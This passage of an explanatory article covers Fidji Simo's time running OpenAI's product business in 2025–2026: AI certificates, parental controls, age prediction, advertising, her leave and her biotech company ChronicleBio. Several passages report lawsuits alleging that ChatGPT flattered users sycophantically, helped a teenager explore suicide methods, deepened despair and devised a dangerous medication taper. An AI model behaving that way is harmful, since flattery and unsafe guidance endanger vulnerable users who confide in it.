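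She also wrote that workers with AI skills earn more. In a later announcement OpenAI put the difference at about 50%. People who learn a new technology early may already be more ambitious or better paid than others in their field, so a course would not necessarily raise someone's pay by half. OpenAI would benefit from the training in any case. Simo noted that most companies she talked to wanted their employees to know how to use OpenAI's tools, so each certificate would also prepare someone to use its products.

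Fortune observed that the platform would address a disruption that ChatGPT had helped cause. Josh Bersin's *OpenAI Gets Into Job Placement While The Job Market Crashes* (2025) compared the announcement with how LinkedIn presented its recruiting product in 2008, when employers were worried about digital skills instead of AI. LinkedIn later bought a training company, so combining job search with courses was not new.

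OpenAI launched the first courses in December 2025, offering AI Foundations inside ChatGPT to employees of Walmart, John Deere and other pilot partners, and a separate course for teachers on Coursera, an online learning site (OpenAI, 2025). Finishing AI Foundations earned a course certificate, while the full OpenAI Certification required more courses and a practical project. In January 2026, Chaya Nayak told a committee of Congress that the goal was still 10 million and that OpenAI planned to launch the jobs platform "soon" (Nayak, 2026). Nayak was in charge of both projects.

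In March Simo told employees that OpenAI was pausing its "side quests" to focus on coding and other uses that make people more productive, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The following month, Rumage's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (2026) still listed the jobs platform, which could easily have counted as a side quest, among the company's active projects, with a launch due by mid-2026. OpenAI does not appear to have launched it by late 2026. When OpenAI (2026) introduced three new courses that June, it mentioned neither the platform nor the 10 million target.

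Certification has also remained much narrower than Simo promised. According to OpenAI's help pages, the app for earning OpenAI's certificates in ChatGPT was open in late 2026 only to invited organisations with business or education accounts. Everyone else can take free courses at OpenAI Academy, its training site. The basic course takes 60 to 75 minutes, and learners earn a badge by scoring at least 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions, which they can retake. OpenAI tells learners that the badges "are not certifications". Simo had wanted something more demanding than the usual "click-through certifications".

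More than 4 million people had engaged with the Academy's material by September 2026, up from 2 million when Simo announced the scheme, according to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). That number includes people outside the United States and does not show how many finished a course. OpenAI did not say how many Americans it had certified.

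## Running and leaving OpenAI's product business, August 2025 to 2026

Simo started at OpenAI in August 2025. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore methods of killing himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), their claims included wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. They also alleged that OpenAI had chosen not to block conversations about self-harm, although it blocked requests for copyrighted material.

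### Mental health as a first task

In November Simo told *Wired* that mental health had been one of her first projects at OpenAI, along with the certificates in AI skills. She said she had seen at once that the company needed to address it. In the same interview, which Paoli (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*, she said Meta had not done well at "actually anticipating the risks that our products would create in society". She thought OpenAI had the culture and priorities to deal with such risks early.

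Simo had run Facebook's main app, so this was partly a judgement on her own work. It is less clear that OpenAI was doing better. In the same interview she said, "Every week new behaviors emerge with features that we launch," which describes finding risks after release. Some of this is unavoidable, because a test with a few thousand people will miss problems that appear once in a million conversations. But unhappy teenagers confiding in a chatbot is common enough to foresee, and OpenAI had no parental controls when the Raine family sued.

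### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September 2025. A parent invites a teenager to link their accounts, and once the teenager accepts, ChatGPT shows less graphic content, fewer viral challenges and less sexual, romantic or violent role play. Only the parent can turn this filter off. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, disable its voice, memory and image features, and keep their child's conversations out of model training, but they cannot read those conversations.

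If OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager with a linked account may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see acute distress, they alert the parents by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would sometimes raise false alarms, and argued that this was better than staying silent.

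The main weakness of the parental controls is that teenagers have to agree to them. They can also unlink their accounts later, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out, although the parent is then notified. A teenager hiding suicidal thoughts from the family may be among the least likely to agree.

Age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026, does not need the family's cooperation. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day they are active and the age they gave. By autumn 2026 the signals also included general conversation topics. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that ChatGPT applies its teen protections if the model judges that the user is a minor or is unsure. Adults whom it misjudges can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie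 or an identity document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days.

Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI introduced it while preparing to allow adult content in ChatGPT. This makes mistakes more serious. Although an adult classified as a teenager is only inconvenienced, a teenager classified as an adult could be exposed to sexual material that ChatGPT had previously refused to produce for anyone.

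### How many users were in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of serious distress each week, and reported how well an updated GPT-5 responded to them. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. The table combines the results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with the company's user count at the time, 800 million a week.

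| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people | about 560,000 | about 1.2 million | about 1.2 million |
| Acceptable answers on a hard test, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers on the same test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

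Some people belong in more than one column, so the numbers cannot be added together. Because the conditions are rare, even a small rate of false positives can greatly inflate the numbers. Suppose that 70 out of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all 70 but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will flag about 170, more than twice the true number.

OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory answers in actual use had fallen by 65% to 80% since August. It did not give the starting rate in its announcement, so it is unclear how many bad answers people still received. The company defined a good answer itself, with advice from clinicians, who agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings. The improvement on the hard tests is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in the model's behaviour, but it does not show whether the people in these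 conversations were better off afterwards.

Critics thought the approach was too limited. City AM's *ChatGPT* described the upgrade as an "illusion of care" and noted that even small percentages of ChatGPT's users amounted to millions of people. Experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* warned that chatbots can encourage dependence and reinforce harmful patterns of thought, particularly in people with a history of mental illness. A reminder that friends matter may do little for a user who prefers ChatGPT because it is always available.

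On 6 November 2025, lawyers for six adults and one teenager filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits claimed OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (too ready to flatter and agree with users). If there were such warnings, OpenAI had foreseen the risk. It released GPT-4o in May 2024, when Simo was on its board but did not yet run its products.

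A San Francisco judge decided in January 2026 to coordinate 13 of the cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In October Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, whose family says months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering.

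Simo's responsibility for this is hard to separate from Altman's. Parental controls were a product decision and clearly hers. Retraining a model to respond better to delusions also involves the research and safety teams, which reported to Altman.

### ChatGPT Health and advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which offers a more secure setting for sensitive medical questions. Simo led the work. In *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, Hinchliffe (2026) thought Simo's experience as a patient had influenced her decision to prioritize it. Of the products OpenAI introduced under Simo, ChatGPT Health came closest to the kind of help she had described in her 2025 essay.

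Keeping medical information secure does not make the answers correct. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to taper off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Nothing in the published summary suggests that she was using ChatGPT Health, but a product that invites medical questions will attract more of them, including questions that only a doctor who knows the patient should answer.

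Simo also brought advertising to ChatGPT, as observers had predicted when OpenAI hired her. In February 2026, she explained the system to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*. The ads work more like Google's search ads, which respond to what a person is looking for at that moment, than like the Facebook ads she had helped build. Someone who asks ChatGPT to compare running shoes might see an ad for running shoes, whatever their age or hobbies.

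The model writes its answer without access to any ad in the conversation, so the advertiser cannot influence what it writes. If the user asks about the ad, the model gets access to it and gives what Simo called a completely neutral assessment, even if that means saying the product is not very good. She acknowledged that some brands would hate this. OpenAI does not show ads to users it has identified as under 18.

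This design addresses the most obvious objection, that companies could pay for better recommendations. But OpenAI still has an interest in keeping people talking, since longer conversations give it more chances to show ads. That interest conflicts with its mental health work, in which it tries to persuade some users to rely on ChatGPT less. Anthropic, maker of the rival chatbot Claude, had already run commercials attacking OpenAI over advertising.

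Simo told Heath that ads would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue for "probably forever". Heath thought the claim needed testing, because the company was considering an IPO. Even if it holds, a business can depend on its advertisers long before they supply half of its income, as Instacart did. The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* reported that in July 2026, after Simo had gone on leave, her former division was still expanding in advertising.

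### From Code Red to the superapp

In December 2025, under pressure from Google and Anthropic, OpenAI declared an internal "Code Red", an emergency effort to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Simo told Heath that it applied only to the teams working on ChatGPT and on research for products, not to Altman's long-term research groups. She hoped the release of a new model would soon end it.

She was still interested in a wide range of products. In the same interview, she said OpenAI was exploring a kind of social network in which people's AI agents would help them manage their relationships, although "we haven't cracked what that will look like". A month later, she told staff to drop their "side quests", and OpenAI disclosed a plan to combine ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its browser in one desktop "superapp".

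A person who researches a problem in the browser, discusses it in ChatGPT and then asks Codex to write a program has to carry the information from one tool to the next. The superapp could keep it all in one place. It would also let OpenAI introduce ChatGPT's large audience to tools that businesses pay for. However, people who only want a simple chatbot may find the new program harder to use.

OpenAI made exceptions to its new focus on coding and productivity. On 2 April, Simo announced that the company was buying TBPN, a technology talk show.

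ChatGPT continued to grow. It had 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, and OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total across the company by 29 September 2026. Simo ran the product for only about half of that time. The superapp was still unfinished when she resigned in July.

### A new title, leave and resignation

By March 2026 Simo oversaw nearly two-thirds of the company. She told *Business Insider* that OpenAI had given her the responsibilities of a CEO so that she could run her part of it autonomously. She said that Altman deferred to her on decisions he did not feel strongly about, and that they would "debate it out" on the others. Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026) argued that two chief executives rarely work well together and that Simo did not seem to be Altman's equal.

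*Business Insider* still called her CEO of Applications at the end of March. Within days, her title had changed to CEO of AGI Deployment. Her duties appear to have stayed much the same, but the new title referred to OpenAI's long-term goal instead of its current products.

On 3 April Simo told staff that she would take several weeks of medical leave because of a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic condition for which she had postponed tests and treatment in order not to miss a day of work. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* described how the company covered for her:

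- **Greg Brockman**, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over the product teams.
- **Jason Kwon**, the chief strategy officer, **Sarah Friar**, the chief financial officer, and **Denise Dresser**, the chief revenue officer, divided business and operations among themselves. Kwon's share included OpenAI's work with governments.

Her memo also announced that chief operating officer Brad Lightcap was moving to special projects under Altman, with Dresser taking on most of his old job, and that marketing chief Kate Rouch was stepping down to recover from cancer. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight*, saw the number of people needed to replace Simo as a sign of how much she had been doing, though it may equally suggest that OpenAI had given one executive too much.

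Simo announced on 9 July that she would become a part-time adviser rather than return full-time. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* (Ray, 2026), she wrote that her recovery would be "much longer and more complex than I had anticipated". There was no sign of a dispute with Altman or the board.

OpenAI made the temporary arrangement largely permanent. Brockman kept the products, including ChatGPT and Codex, and Kwon and Friar divided most of the remaining work. Hinchliffe described Kwon's share as larger, since Friar was busy preparing for the IPO. The company did not plan to replace Simo, and CNBC called Brockman its new second-in-command, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). Simo had actively run the business for less than eight months.

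### ChronicleBio

Since leaving her post, Simo has stayed in OpenAI's leadership chat channel, where she regularly talks to Altman and Brockman. While concentrating on her recovery, she is also working on ChronicleBio, the company she co-founded to study complex chronic illnesses. She described the company's work to Forlini (2026) in *Former OpenAI exec Fidji Simo discusses her battle with POTS*.

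Doctors define conditions such as POTS by their symptoms, but the same symptoms may have different causes, such as a problem with the immune system or with the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. ChronicleBio collects blood samples, measures many of their features and uses AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to look for groups of patients with similar biology. It could then test a drug only on the group likely to benefit.

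Suppose a drug works in one of five equally common forms of a disease. 20% of patients improve without it, and 70% of those with the right form improve with it. In a trial that gives the drug to 100 patients of all kinds, about 30 will improve, compared with 20 out of 100 on a placebo. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the company might abandon a drug that works very well for a fifth of patients. If researchers could identify those patients first, they would see 70% improve instead of 20%, a difference that even a small trial could detect.

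By August 2026, according to company figures, ChronicleBio had drawn blood 890 times from 709 patients in Utah, Arizona, Texas and India. It had raised $15 million, stored more than 3,500 tubes and produced 153 terabytes of data, which Forlini noted was more than three times the amount used to train GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. That comparison is a poor guide to how much the company can learn, because finding reliable groups depends more on the number of patients than on the amount of data about each one, which averages more than 200 gigabytes.

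Simo said that the company had already found five "sub-diseases" with different biology. If all 709 patients fell into one of the five, each group would have about 140 patients on average. Software that sorts patients into groups will usually find some, whether or not they matter medically, so the test is whether patients in different groups respond differently to treatment. ChronicleBio planned to begin testing existing drugs on its patients before the end of 2026.

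The company also planned to open sign-ups on 11 August for blood draws at home, which would let people too ill to visit a clinic take part. The first 250 participants would get a free report on their condition, and others would pay $400, which Simo said was what the test cost the company.
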